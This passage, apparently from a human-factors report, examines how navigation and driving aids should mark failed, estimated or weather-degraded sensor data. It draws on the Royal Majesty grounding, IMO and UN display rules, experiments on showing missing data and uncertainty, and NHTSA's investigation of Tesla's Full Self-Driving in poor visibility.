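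The cable ran through an area where people sometimes walked, and its connection came apart. The ship's log shows a first interruption 52 minutes after departure and a lasting one from about 13:11 on 9 June. (The NTSB says the crew missed the error for "more than 34 hours", while Lee and See give 24; the log supports a figure of about 33.) With no satellite signal, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which starts from the last known position and uses speed and compass heading to estimate the ship's movement since then. The filled-in position made no allowance for wind or current. An east-northeast wind was pushing the ship sideways. At the rate the NTSB estimated for such a wind, about a third of a knot, the error would grow by about eight miles a day.

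When the receiver changed mode, it did four things to signal the change:

| Signal | What became of it |
|---|---|
| A series of chirps, like a wristwatch alarm, lasting one second in all | The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officer on watch probably couldn't hear it |
| The letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high | No officer noticed them before the grounding |
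| A status code marking the position as invalid | The autopilot's software did not read it |
| A switch that could set off a separate alarm | The installer had connected nothing to it |

The officers had seen the letters before and knew what they meant. They also looked at that screen often, because the master required them to plot the ship's position on a chart every hour, and they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver. But the coordinates looked normal, changing steadily and staying close to the planned route, and the officers could copy them without paying attention to the letters beside them. If the receiver had shown dashes instead, the next officer to plot a position would have had no coordinates to copy. Dashes would also have hidden an estimate that was useful for the first few hours. A better design might have shown the coordinates in a different form, with the word "estimated"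 and the time of the last satellite fix.

The hourly plotting couldn't reveal the error, though it looked like a check on the automation, because both used the same GPS figures. The chart, the console and the receiver therefore all matched.

The autopilot kept steering by these positions because two manufacturers had made different assumptions. Raytheon, which built the receiver, used a common marine electronics data standard that had no mode code for dead reckoning. The receiver therefore labelled all its positions as GPS and marked the dead-reckoned ones only with an "invalid" code. STN Atlas, which built the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without a signal to leave the position fields empty, stop transmitting, or repeat the same position. Any of these would have produced an alarm or a visible change on the console. Instead, the receiver kept sending new, changing coordinates marked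 "invalid", which set off no alarm, and the main display went from satellite positions to estimates without any change the officers could see.

The autopilot checked the GPS position against its own dead-reckoning calculation and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations drew on the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost perfectly. The ship also had an independent source, a radio navigation system called Loran-C, which was working and showed the correct position where the ship ran aground. The autopilot could use only one receiver at a time, so it couldn't compare the two.

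The officers had also learned to expect other signs of a GPS failure. When the GPS failed on earlier voyages, usually for a few minutes, the map had jumped about and the autopilot's loud alarm had generally gone off. On this voyage the map moved smoothly and the alarm stayed silent. The NTSB concluded that the officers had come to depend on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, instead of the letters on the receiver.

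An automatic logger on the bridge did show that something was wrong. It printed the speed it got from the GPS, and from 13:11 on 9 June every reading was 12.7 knots. The officers' records show that the ship averaged nearly 19 knots over the voyage and about 14 in its last ten hours. A test for unchanging values would have caught the repeated reading within hours, but the logger was there to keep a record, and nothing checked its figures.

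As the ship neared land, the officers also discounted what they could see because the map was convincing. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane because it appeared when and where he expected it. The echo was probably from another buoy, 15 miles away. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He also took no action when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead.

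The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, their training and the design of the equipment. It found that a connected external alarm, or an alarm that kept sounding until someone silenced it, would have alerted the crew soon after they left Bermuda. This is likely, because they already understood what the letters meant. But the alarm would also have sounded during the earlier, brief losses of signal, and the crew might have learned to silence it without looking. The safer fix was to mark the position on the main console, which the officers used for steering, and to have the autopilot compare GPS with Loran-C.

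### Maritime rules for marking doubtful data

Current international rules ask for such a mark on a ship's displays. IMO's *Performance Standards for the Presentation of Navigation-Related Information on Shipborne Navigational Displays* (2004), from the UN agency for shipping, recommends that displays show the source and validity of information and, where possible, its integrity, meaning how far the user can depend on it. They should clearly mark anything invalid or of low integrity, in words, symbols or figures. The standard also sets out colours and sounds:

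| Status | Colour | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm that no one has acknowledged | Flashing red | Yes |
| Acknowledged alarm, or invalid information | Steady red | No |
| Important indication, such as low integrity | Yellow | None, unless another IMO rule requires it |
| Normal | None needed; green is optional | No |

Symbols should differ in features such as shape or size as well as colour, which helps officers who can't easily tell red from green and those reading a dimmed screen at night.

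Several of the rules cover missing data. Ships broadcast their identity, position and course over a radio system called AIS, and if an item is absent from another ship's message, the display should mark it as missing. If the signal from a tracked ship disappears, the display should put a "lost target" symbol at the ship's last position and sound an alarm. The ship is probably still there, and removing it from the display would make the water look empty. Displays should also make the user immediately aware if the picture freezes.

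On the *Royal Majesty*, these rules would have required the main console to show the position in yellow or red. But yellow marks every kind of low integrity, so an officer can't tell from yellow alone whether a position is old, estimated or merely imprecise, and also needs to see the source. Steady red is also ambiguous, because it marks both invalid data and acknowledged alarms. A change of colour is silent, so someone has to be looking to notice it, unless the loss of the input also counts as an alarm under another rule.

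A colour scheme would not have helped if the console had still ignored the "invalid" code. IMO's *Adoption of New and Amended Performance Standards* addresses this problem for integrated bridges, which bring several instruments together at one workstation. Under these standards, each part should report its own status and the delay and validity of its essential data, and the system should identify the loss of a source. The display should also show, at least on request, whether a figure came from a sensor, a calculation or a person. IEC (2021), a later technical standard for integrated navigation systems, includes requirements for delays, plausibility checks and marking data.

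IMO's *Amendments to the Performance Standards for the Presentation of Navigation-Related Information* (2019) updated the display rules but did not change the part on validity. The amended version applies to radar, electronic charts and integrated navigation systems installed since 1 January 2024, and to other navigation displays installed since 1 July 2025. The 2004 version still covers equipment installed between July 2008 and those dates. Both versions are recommendations to governments, and neither covers equipment installed before July 2008.

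### When highlighting an estimate makes the data look better

The rules assume that a visible mark will make an officer more careful. Experiments with graphs give some reason to doubt that it always does. In *Where's My Data?*, Song and Szafir (2018) tested 14 ways of showing missing values, seven on line graphs and seven on bar charts, with four groups totalling 303 people recruited online. With line graphs, 66 people compared averages and 80 compared trends. With bar charts, 80 people compared averages and 77 compared trends.

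Each graph showed the number of tweets per minute over an hour. The researchers removed up to 30% of the 60 values at random and filled the gaps with zeros, with the average of the remaining values, or with points on a straight line between the neighbouring values. They told participants they had "guessed" the missing values and showed them how each mark looked. Participants then decided, for example, which half-hour had more tweets on average. They also rated their confidence and how credible, complete and reliable the data seemed, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Song and Szafir combined the ratings for completeness and reliability into a score for perceived data quality.

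These are the results for four of the line-graph designs. Guessing would give 50% correct answers.

| How the graph treated missing values | Perceived quality, averages | Correct answers, averages | Perceived quality, trends | Correct answers, trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates with error bars, on an unbroken line | 4.53 | 76.5% | 4.85 | 64.9% |
| Estimates and their connecting lines in colour | 4.30 | 77.0% | 4.76 | 61.6% |
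| Estimates with error bars, on a broken line | 3.85 | 76.0% | 4.06 | 63.6% |
| Values left out | 3.60 | 74.0% | 4.19 | 62.6% |

The design changed people's ratings of the data by up to almost a point, but it had no significant effect on how often they were right. People rated the data higher when estimates were highlighted on an unbroken line than when the missing values were left out. The two designs with error bars contained the same information, so one was probably rated lower because its line was broken.

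On bar charts, the design did affect how accurately people compared averages. They were right 83% of the time with coloured bars and 75% with dashed outlines, and they also gave lower ratings to the data shown with dashed outlines. Another problem with bar charts is that a missing bar looks the same as a value of zero.

The experiments compare one way of marking filled-in values with another, or with leaving the values out. No group saw filled-in values drawn exactly like real ones, so the experiments don't show that highlighting an estimate makes people trust it more than leaving it unmarked would. People did take the gaps into account, giving lower ratings as the share of missing data rose.

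More worryingly, neat presentation seems to have made a bad estimate look more credible. Zeros were a poor substitute for missing values in this data. On line graphs, people answered 71% of questions about averages correctly with zeros, compared with 81% with straight-line estimates. Yet they found the data more credible when the zeros had error bars and sat on an unbroken line than when zeros were shown any other way. In the trend task, the credibility rating for this design was 4.83, against 4.49 for zeros overall.

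An officer who sees an estimated road temperature in a bright colour, with a tidy error bar, may conclude that the software has noticed the fault and dealt with it, which is a problem if the mark is meant to make people cautious. Song and Szafir suggest that displays for high-risk decisions should lower the apparent quality of flawed data without biasing how people read it. A break in the line fits this advice, since it lowered the quality ratings and had no significant effect on accuracy. Dashed bars show the risk of going further, because a graph that looks worse can also be harder to read. On the bridge display, the line could stop at the last real reading, with the estimate shown separately under a label such as "estimate from weather station", though these experiments did not test that combination.

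Earlier studies suggest that people's preferences are a poor guide to how missing data should be shown. Song and Szafir describe a study by Eaton, Plaisant and Drizd in which participants preferred graphs that marked missing data explicitly. But the participants interpreted graphs confidently even when critical data was missing, and the study found no significant difference between the ways of showing missing data.

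### Showing how uncertain an estimate is

A label shows that a value is an estimate, but not how far off it might be. Suppose the software estimates the road temperature at 1 °C, with a 95% range from −1 °C to 3 °C. The range shows that the road may be at or below freezing, which an operator could miss if the display showed only the 1 °C estimate.

Sarma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Use of Uncertainty Visualisations for Imputations of Data*, tested whether people make good use of uncertainty ranges for estimates of missing values. They gave 202 people scatterplots based on 50 data points, with a value missing from 30% or 50% of the points. One group saw only the complete points. A second group also saw the estimates of the missing values, as hollow circles. The other four groups saw how uncertain each estimate was, as a bar covering the 95% range, a probability curve, a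 strip that faded towards less likely values, or an animation that jumped between possible values.

In this experiment, points in one of two coloured groups were more likely to have a missing value, so leaving out the incomplete points distorted the chart. Song and Szafir had removed values at random, which leaves the remaining data representative and may explain why their designs made so little difference to accuracy. Sensor failures are often not random either. If the bridge probe tends to fail on wet, freezing nights, a chart that leaves those nights out will make the winter look too mild.

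When people estimated an average, every way of showing the estimates probably reduced their tendency to guess too low. The bars came closest to removing it. But for each of the four designs that showed uncertainty, there was at least a 90% probability that answers varied more from person to person. The hollow circles reduced the error without this added variation, though probably by less than the bars did.

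Judging a trend was harder. The bars and probability curves tended to make people's errors larger, and the hollow circles probably helped only when 30% of the data was missing. At 50%, only the animation seemed to help. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people struggled to combine so many uncertain points, 15 or 25 per graph. An officer reading a single road temperature has only one range to consider, so the trend results are a weak argument against showing that range.

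The marks also affected confidence. When estimating averages, a typical participant who saw only the complete points had a 64% chance of rating their confidence at 3 or more out of 5, compared with 52% for hollow circles and 31% for range bars. The group that saw only the complete points was the most confident and also the most biased. All six groups had a written note of how much data was missing, so the note alone did not make people as cautious as marks on the points did. This is evidence against putting a general warning in the corner of the screen and leaving the values unmarked.

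*Visualization of missing data* (2024), a survey of the field, describes another experiment, which suggests the opposite. It compared a display that gave only the number of missing values with one that showed estimates of them with error bars. People who saw the estimates thought more about the quality of the data and made decisions more consistently, but they were also more confident. The results may differ because these people were exploring data to reach a decision, whereas Sarma's participants were estimating set quantities. Designers can't yet assume that marking an estimate will make people either more or less confident.

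Sarma and colleagues found that people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Confidence correlated only weakly with the size of their errors for averages (−0.16) and showed no link for trends. If duty officers report feeling more cautious with a new display, that is not evidence that they make better decisions.

All these experiments used chart-reading tasks. Participants in the two crowdsourced studies worked online, with little at stake and no other duties, and judged a whole graph instead of acting on a live reading. An officer on a night shift might, like the officers on the *Royal Majesty*, miss a mark that these participants noticed easily. But an officer who knows the road would understand better than the participants what an error of 2 °C means. For a single reading close to a decision limit, the evidence reasonably supports showing the estimate with its range and source,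 for example "≈ 1 °C (−1 to 3), from weather station; probe silent since 01:40".

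## Showing that weather or dirt has degraded a sensor

A camera with wet snow on its lens keeps sending current pictures, and part of each picture is still usable. Dashes for a missing reading or an age label for an old one therefore don't fit this case. The duty officer needs to know how much of the bridge deck the decision aid can still check, and whether that is enough for the decision.

### How weather and dirt impair cameras and radar

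A camera records light, while a radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes, so the same weather affects them differently.

| Condition | Effect on a camera | Effect on a radar |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops on the lens blur the picture, and wet roads reflect lights | Raindrops absorb and scatter the signal, so distant echoes weaken |
| Fog | Droplets scatter light, so distant objects fade into grey | Little |
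| Glare from a low sun | Bright light overloads part of the picture and hides what is there | None |
| Airborne dust | Much like fog, but it can arrive within seconds | Usually little |
| Snow | Flakes hide distant objects, and settled snow covers road markings and the lens | Wet snow on the radar's cover can block the signal |
| Dirt | A smear hides the same part of every picture | A thick or wet layer weakens the signal |

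Fog scatters light strongly because its droplets, about a hundredth of a millimetre across, are much larger than a wavelength of light. The droplets are far smaller than the four-millimetre waves of a typical car radar, which pass through almost unhindered. Raindrops are closer in size to the radar's waves, and heavy rain can weaken an echo until the receiver can't detect it. A car with both optical sensors and radar may still have one working when weather disables the other.

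In uniform fog, an object's contrast with its background shrinks by the same proportion with every extra metre of distance. If *V* is the visibility, taken here as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, the share remaining at distance *d* is 0.05 raised to the power *d*/*V*. If the bridge aid needs 20% of the contrast to recognise ice, it can check the deck out to about 0.54 × *V*, which is 107 metres when the visibility is 200 metres and 54 metres when it is 100. The near end of the deck may still look clear on the officer's screen.

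### Why gradual loss is harder to show than a dropout

A dropout starts at a definite time, so the display can simply report "no data since 01:40". When snow gradually covers a lens, however, someone has to choose a measure of degradation, such as the share of the picture that is still usable, and decide how much loss is worth reporting.

The sensor's output may also give no sign of what is missing. When rain hides a car from a radar, the radar receives no echo from the car, just as if the road were empty. The blank area on the weather map posed the same problem, but here the radar is running normally and its readings are up to date.

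The same loss of camera range can be harmless at low speed and dangerous at high speed. A car travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop, where *t* is the driver's reaction time and *a* is the braking deceleration. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) needs 39 metres. At twice that speed it needs 109 metres. If fog cuts the distance at which the cameras can pick out a stopped car to 60 metres, the slower car can still stop in time but the faster one can't. A driver who saw only a message that the cameras were "60% degraded" would have to work out whether the car could stop in time.

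It is therefore often more useful to tell a driver or duty officer what the aid can still do. "Camera covers the first 50 m of deck" is easier to act on than a score for image quality, because the officer knows how long the bridge is. Such a message is harder to produce, because the designer has to work out separately for fog, snow and glare how image quality affects the aid's performance.

### Graded displays and threshold warnings

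A threshold warning appears when the measure of degradation passes a set limit. A graded display shows the measure all the time, for example as a bar with several steps or a symbol that fades.

Suppose wet snow gradually covers the bridge camera, and the usable part of the picture falls steadily from 100% at midnight to 30% at 02:00. If the system only warns the officer when it reaches 50%, the officer gets no sign of trouble until about 01:26. An on-screen bar showing the usable percentage would already have fallen to 65% by 01:00, giving the officer time to send a patrol while the roads were still easy to drive.

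The officer would have had to look at the bar, though. A slow change seldom attracts attention, and an officer who glances at the bar every few minutes may get used to each new level. The bar also doesn't show what to do at 65%, whereas a warning can include an instruction. The warning's weakness is that it appears at 49% but not at 51%, although the two pictures are almost the same.

If the camera's picture quality hovers around the limit, a simple threshold warning will switch on and off repeatedly. The usual fix is to set two limits, so that the warning comes on at 50%, for instance, and goes off only when quality has recovered to 65%. The drawback is that the warning sometimes stays on when the picture is good enough to use.

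The two methods work well together. A bar with a marked line shows both the trend and the point at which the aid becomes unsafe to use, and a separate alert can sound when the bar reaches the line. The line could also move with the task, so that a car's limit rises with its speed, as the stopping-distance example suggests.

### Symbols that fade or break up

Designers often show that data is poor by blurring, fading or breaking up the symbol that represents it. Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, tested whether people understand such symbols. In their first study, participants were able to sort, order and rank icons from five sets, each meant to represent different levels of uncertainty. The second study used three of these sets.

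In one study, participants watched a simulated radar screen and decided whether each contact was hostile or friendly. The screen showed how sure the system was of each contact's identity in one of three ways: a degraded icon with a probability beside it, a normal icon with a probability, or a degraded icon alone. People who saw only the degraded icons did better than the others on some measures and as well on the rest. This gives designers short of screen space some reason to leave the probability off degraded icons.

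All three displays gave some information about uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't show how much that information improves on having none. The uncertainty was also about what a contact was, whereas a dirty camera may miss an object altogether, leaving no icon to degrade. The display would then have to mark the problem on something that is always on the screen, such as the outline of the area the camera covers.

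Later work gives less support to degraded icons. Kolbeinsson (2013), in *Visualising uncertainty in aircraft cockpits*, had people fly a simulator while reading icons that showed uncertainty. Two sets of degraded icons came from earlier research, and a third, new set changed shape and colour. People read the shape-changing icons much more accurately and slightly more confidently. Their readings of the degraded icons varied more, and they made more errors with them even without time pressure or distraction.

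The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. People can easily rank icons from clear to broken when they see them side by side. To read one icon alone, they have to remember what the others look like. A half-faded icon has no feature that identifies it as half-faded, but a change of shape provides one.

Bisantz and colleagues (2005), in *Displaying uncertainty*, found few differences in performance between display formats, but people did better when the display gave the uncertainty in finer steps. This favours graded displays over threshold warnings, which have only two steps. The bridge camera's display could reasonably use a symbol with four or five distinct shapes and show the covered distance in metres beside it. Finger and Bisantz's result suggests that the number might add little, but their number was a probability, which most people find harder to use than a distance.

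### A cruise-control display that faded in the rain

Reading an icon is easier than noticing it change while driving. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested a graded display on 24 drivers aged 25 to 40 in a simulator. Adaptive cruise control uses radar to follow the car ahead at a set gap, which was 1.5 seconds in the simulation. The simulated system could use up to about a third of the car's braking power to keep that gap. When the radar detected no car ahead, the simulated car drove at 55 mph, so a radar failure could make it speed up towards a vehicle still ahead.

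The display was a small screen on the dashboard with a single yellow shape. Three quantities controlled it:

| Quantity | How to calculate it | Effect on the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Time headway | Gap ÷ own speed | A shorter headway moved the shape down the screen |
| Time to collision | Gap ÷ closing speed | A shorter time made the shape taller |
| Closing speed | Own speed − speed of the car ahead | Faster closing made the shape wider |

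A driver travelling at 25 metres per second, 37.5 metres behind a car travelling at 20 metres per second, has a headway of 1.5 seconds and a time to collision of 7.5 seconds. The shape was a triangle, like a yield sign, when the driver was closing in or matching the other car's speed, and a trapezoid when the other car was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the point beyond which the cruise control could not brake hard enough. When the driver closed in quickly, the triangle grew and crossed these lines.

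The display also faded from bright yellow through pale yellow to light grey as the rain grew heavier, showing how far the driver could depend on the information. When rain made the radar lose the car ahead, the shape froze until the radar recovered, then jumped to its correct position.

Each driver made four 20-minute drives, two of them with cruise control available. Some drivers had the display throughout and the others never had it. In the traffic drives, the car ahead sometimes braked too hard for the cruise control to keep the gap. In the rain drives, the car ahead changed speed gently, and the failures came from the radar. The radar failures lasted from half a second to just over five seconds. They grew longer and more frequent until the middle of each spell of rain, then shorter and less frequent.

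| | Heavy traffic | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Why the cruise control failed | The car ahead braked too hard | The radar lost the car ahead |
| What the display showed | The triangle swelled past the dashed lines | The shape faded, and froze during each failure |
| Result | No collisions with the display, five without it; faster and more frequent braking | No significant effect on braking |

The traffic result is encouraging, although there were only five collisions and they may have involved fewer than five drivers. But the radar was working in those drives, so the result concerns the limits of the brakes, not a degraded sensor. The rain drives tested whether the display could reveal a degraded input, and the display gave no measurable help in them.

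One reason is that drivers had already switched the system off. A sensor failure could occur only when the cruise control was on, and drivers made just 46 braking responses in all the rain drives with it. Seppelt and Lee gave drivers a reason to keep using it by paying a bonus of up to $5 for holding the 1.5-second gap. Yet in half of the 74 takeovers in rain, the driver pressed the "off" button while still well clear of the car ahead, often when the rain was light. Seeing and hearing the rain seems to have been enough warning.

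That explanation doesn't cover every driver. In 22 of the 74 cases, the driver took over in an emergency, with an average of about 1.5 seconds left before a collision. Thirteen of these cases came from drivers without the display and nine from drivers with it. The difference favors the display, but it is too small to distinguish from chance.

The display's design may also have been at fault. Seppelt and Lee concluded that the fading colour masked the frozen shape, which was the more direct sign of a failure. A pale grey shape is hard to see, so the display became fainter just when the driver needed to notice it. Even without the fading, freezing was a weak signal. The shape also stays still when the car ahead holds a steady distance, which is what the driver wants, and a half-second freeze is easy to miss.

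The drivers could not always check by looking outside. When the rain was heaviest, the simulator cut the sight distance to 10 metres. A 1.5-second gap at 55 mph is about 37 metres, so the car ahead would have been out of sight. In the traffic drives, drivers could see the other car brake and connect that with the growing triangle.

Because the failures eased off in the same pattern as they had built up, Seppelt and Lee could compare how much drivers used the system at the same level of performance while it was degrading and while it was recovering. Drivers had it switched on for less of the time during recovery. The same thing happened in traffic, and the display did not prevent it.

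The lag may have been sensible, since a driver who has just come through heavy rain doesn't know whether more is coming, and switching the system back on takes some effort. But drivers may also have trusted the system for too long at first, or given it up for longer than they needed to. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the bridge officer behaves in the same way, a camera that clears at 03:00 may go unused for the rest of the night. Instead of just removing the warning, the display could show "camera clear since 03:00", though the experiment didn't test a message of that kind.

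The drivers also answered spoken questions about restaurants, which measured how much attention they had to spare. In the rain, those with the continuous display answered in 2.9 seconds on average and those without it in 4.1, with no significant difference in accuracy. A continuous display therefore needn't add to a driver's burden. Some critics argue that continuous displays distract people and that a display should appear only when something goes wrong. The experiment had no group with a threshold warning, so it can't show which approach works better.

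Two features of the study limit how well its results apply to ordinary driving. The periods of rain and traffic in each drive included up to 44 failures, many more than a real driver would meet, which probably made people more alert. Drivers could also see and hear what was causing the failures. They would have no such clue if road salt built up on a radar on a dry day, and a display might then make more difference than it did in the study.

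Seppelt and Lee suggested replacing the fade with a shape drawn in coarser and coarser pixels, following Finger and Bisantz. That would keep the symbol bright. It would probably be better to mark failures separately, for example with a bold outline and "no radar", so that the sign for "less reliable" can't hide the sign for "not working".

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) shows what can happen when drivers get no useful warning that the cameras' view of the road is blocked or too poor. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone to detect what is ahead. When Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to identify when the cameras' view is too poor.

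In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began examining that system. It started with four reported crashes in poor visibility, and had identified nine, one of them fatal, when it published *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026). In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's replies, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

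NHTSA then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA is examining whether the system can detect degradation and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond", and is also reviewing six more incidents that may be related.

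Nine crashes among millions of cars don't give a failure rate. Investigators collected these cases because the cars had crashed, so they leave out drives on which an alert came in time and the driver took over. NHTSA also believes such crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told the regulator that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all of them in a uniform way.

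The timing of an alert matters as much as its presence. In July 2026 NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for four intervals: from the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or hand over, from detection to an alert, and from the alert to disengagement. If recognition and alerting took one second each, a car at 30 metres per second would cover 60 metres before the alert and, on the figures used earlier, need another 109 to stop. If glare hid a stationary car until it was 80 metres away, an alert triggered by the failure to track that car would come too late. The glare itself has to trigger the alert, before there is an obstacle in the road.

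That requires a detector for poor visibility that works separately from vehicle detection, and it will sometimes warn about glare on an empty road. These nuisance warnings give designers a reason to raise the limit or soften the alert.

According to NHTSA, a 2024 Tesla update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The regulator has asked why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to take over. The ships' display rules also use a silent yellow mark for information of low integrity, but a ship's officer usually has minutes to notice it, while a driver has seconds and should be looking at the road. Drivers whose attention has wandered need the alert most, and they are especially likely to miss it if it is silent.

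Tesla may have had a good reason for the change. If the chime sounded whenever the sun was low, drivers might have learned to ignore it. NHTSA has also asked about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections of poor visibility, which caused needless braking, and whether missed detections rose afterward. It wants counts of correct and false detections for two versions of the detector. Without those counts, outsiders can't tell whether the earlier, louder alert was a useful warning or a nuisance.

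Most public information about Tesla's account comes from NHTSA's summaries, because Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked the agency to keep marked parts of the company's first reply secret. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. It is unclear whether that update included the change to the alert.

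Tesla's analysis found that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three, or suggest that it would have made a difference in the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla has also described ways to reduce the camera degradation itself. On an earnings call in April 2025, it announced "direct photon counting" and said it eliminated the degradation caused by glare. Its release notes from December 2024 also mention better camera cleaning. If photon counting does what Tesla said, it would handle glare better than any alert, since the driver would have nothing to compensate for. It might not help in fog or dust, which scatter light from distant objects before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked for the test results and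 a list of the cars that have the feature.

The regulator similarly distinguishes conditions that a car can clear from those it can't. Wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and a change of exposure with some bright lights. An indicator that reported all of these would constantly annoy the driver, who only needs to know about problems that remain after the car has tried to correct them.

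Drivers' expectations also affect how they interpret a lack of alerts. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It asked Tesla whether 15 public statements were accurate. In one, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes this has good reason to assume that the system is working properly in fog if it gives no alert.

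The regulator also wants everything connected with an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras. The document's contents are not public, and its title alone does not establish that radar would have prevented the crashes. Radar can detect a car through fog and glare, but some weather degrades it too, as in the experiment with cruise control. A car with both cameras and radar would still need to show the driver when it had lost one of them.

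Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. Neither a public reply nor a recall had come to light by early December.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

Many countries outside the United States approve new types of vehicle under shared UN rules. One of these rules, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems like FSD that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It has been in force since September 2024. The United States does not apply the UN rules, so they did not govern the cars in the NHTSA investigation.

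The regulation treats a blocked or misaligned sensor as a failure. It usually covers weather under "system boundaries", which are the conditions within which the manufacturer has designed the system to assist, along with any conditions that affect its ability to work as intended.

| Situation | What the driver must get |
|---|---|
| The system identifies that the car is approaching a boundary | Information "with appropriate lead time" |
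| The system identifies that the car has exceeded a boundary | Immediate notice, as the system goes into stand-by |
| The system reaches a boundary and the car starts to drift over a lane marking | A visual warning, plus a sound or vibration |
| A fault, such as a blocked sensor, affects safe operation | At least a visual signal |
| A fault disables only some features | An easily understood visual indication of which features remain or are missing |
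| The driver tries to switch on a feature that a fault has disabled | A notice about the fault |

The first two rows combine advance information with a threshold warning. A system could give the advance information with a bar that shrinks as fog thickens, though the regulation doesn't require a graded display. It does require manufacturers to prevent rapid switching between active and stand-by, which is another case of the flickering problem. Assistance must also end in a way that the driver can control, so a system can't just stop steering when the cameras fail.

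"Appropriate lead time" has no numerical definition. The manufacturer describes its strategy, and the approval authority judges it. A single number would be hard to set because the necessary distance varies so much with speed, but without one, two authorities could accept very different warnings.

The duty to detect a boundary is also weaker than the duty to respond to one. UNECE uses "shall" for what a system must always do and "shall aim to" for what it may not be able to do in every circumstance. A system shall detect and respond to failures that affect its safe operation, such as a blocked sensor, but it shall only aim to detect its boundaries. Mud on a lens therefore falls under the stricter rule, while fog usually falls under the looser one, although either can hide a car from the sensor.

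If a system can't detect one of its declared boundaries, the manufacturer has to document this and satisfy the authority that it doesn't make the system unsafe. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists an April 2026 proposal to revise the text, partly to clarify the requirements on detecting boundaries.

The rules on notifying the driver would not have triggered a warning in some crashes like those in the US investigation. They take effect when the system identifies that it is near or past a boundary, and in some of those crashes it never did. Protection would have had to come earlier, at approval, when the manufacturer had to say whether the system could recognise low sun or dust and, if it couldn't, why it was safe to let the car drive on without a warning.

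## Deciding whether the aid should still give a recommendation

After marking an input as failed, designers still have to decide what the aid should do with its advice. If the bridge probe stops sending data, the aid could continue with the camera and radar, estimate the road temperature, switch to a simpler rule, or give no advice. The choice depends on whether the lost input could change the answer, whether anything can replace it, and whether wrong advice would do more harm than no advice.

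### Four choices after an input fails

The aid can keep giving advice if it marks the failed input and that input couldn't change the advice. A program can test this by repeating the calculation with every plausible value of the missing input. If the road is at 8 °C, the aid predicts no ice whether it assumes heavy snow or a dry sky, so losing the radar makes no difference. At 0 °C the radar could change the advice, because some assumptions produce a warning and others don't. When the aid continues, the officer needs to see what is missing and that the advice doesn't depend on it, for example "No ice expected. Radar missing, no effect at this temperature." That message can become false as the road cools, so the aid has to repeat the test with each new reading.

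An aid can keep giving recommendations based on an estimated value when the missing input matters but has a good substitute. Suppose a weather station beside the bridge usually gives the road temperature to within 2 °C. That is accurate enough for deciding about ice when the estimate is 7 °C, but not when it is 1 °C. The road authority also needs to know how accurate the estimate is on the kind of night when the probe tends to fail. The officer should see the estimate's source and range, as well as a mark on the advice itself, because a busy person may read only the advice. The main danger is that an estimate can get worse while looking the same, as the *Royal Majesty*'s position did. The error in the ship's position reached 17 miles in about 33 hours, an average of half a mile an hour. If the ship's officers could tolerate an error of one mile, the estimate should have expired after about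 two hours.

A fallback mode, in which the aid does a simpler task, makes sense when the remaining inputs can support that task and the designer has tested it separately. Without its camera, the bridge aid could warn whenever the road is below 1 °C and the radar shows rain or snow. It would give more needless warnings, so the officer has to know that the mode has changed and what the aid can no longer do.

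Operators who aren't told that an aid has reduced its service may expect the normal service, or not know how much of it is left. The flight computers of an Airbus A330 normally prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, which means tilting the wings so steeply to the airflow that they lose lift. If the computers reject the airspeed data, they switch to one of several modes with fewer protections. BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, criticised the labelling of these modes in 2012. The message for every reduced mode was "PROT LOST", although some protections remained, and the only explicit sign of the most reduced mode was a red flag beside the speed scale.

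The aid should withhold its recommendation when plausible values of the missing input lead to different advice, no tested substitute or simpler rule exists, and the operator has another way to decide. The screen has to show that the aid has stopped advising, why, and what to do instead, because an operator could mistake an empty space for an all-clear. Withholding also tends to remove help when people need it most. For example, the snow that covers the camera may also be freezing on the deck.

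### The cost of a wrong command

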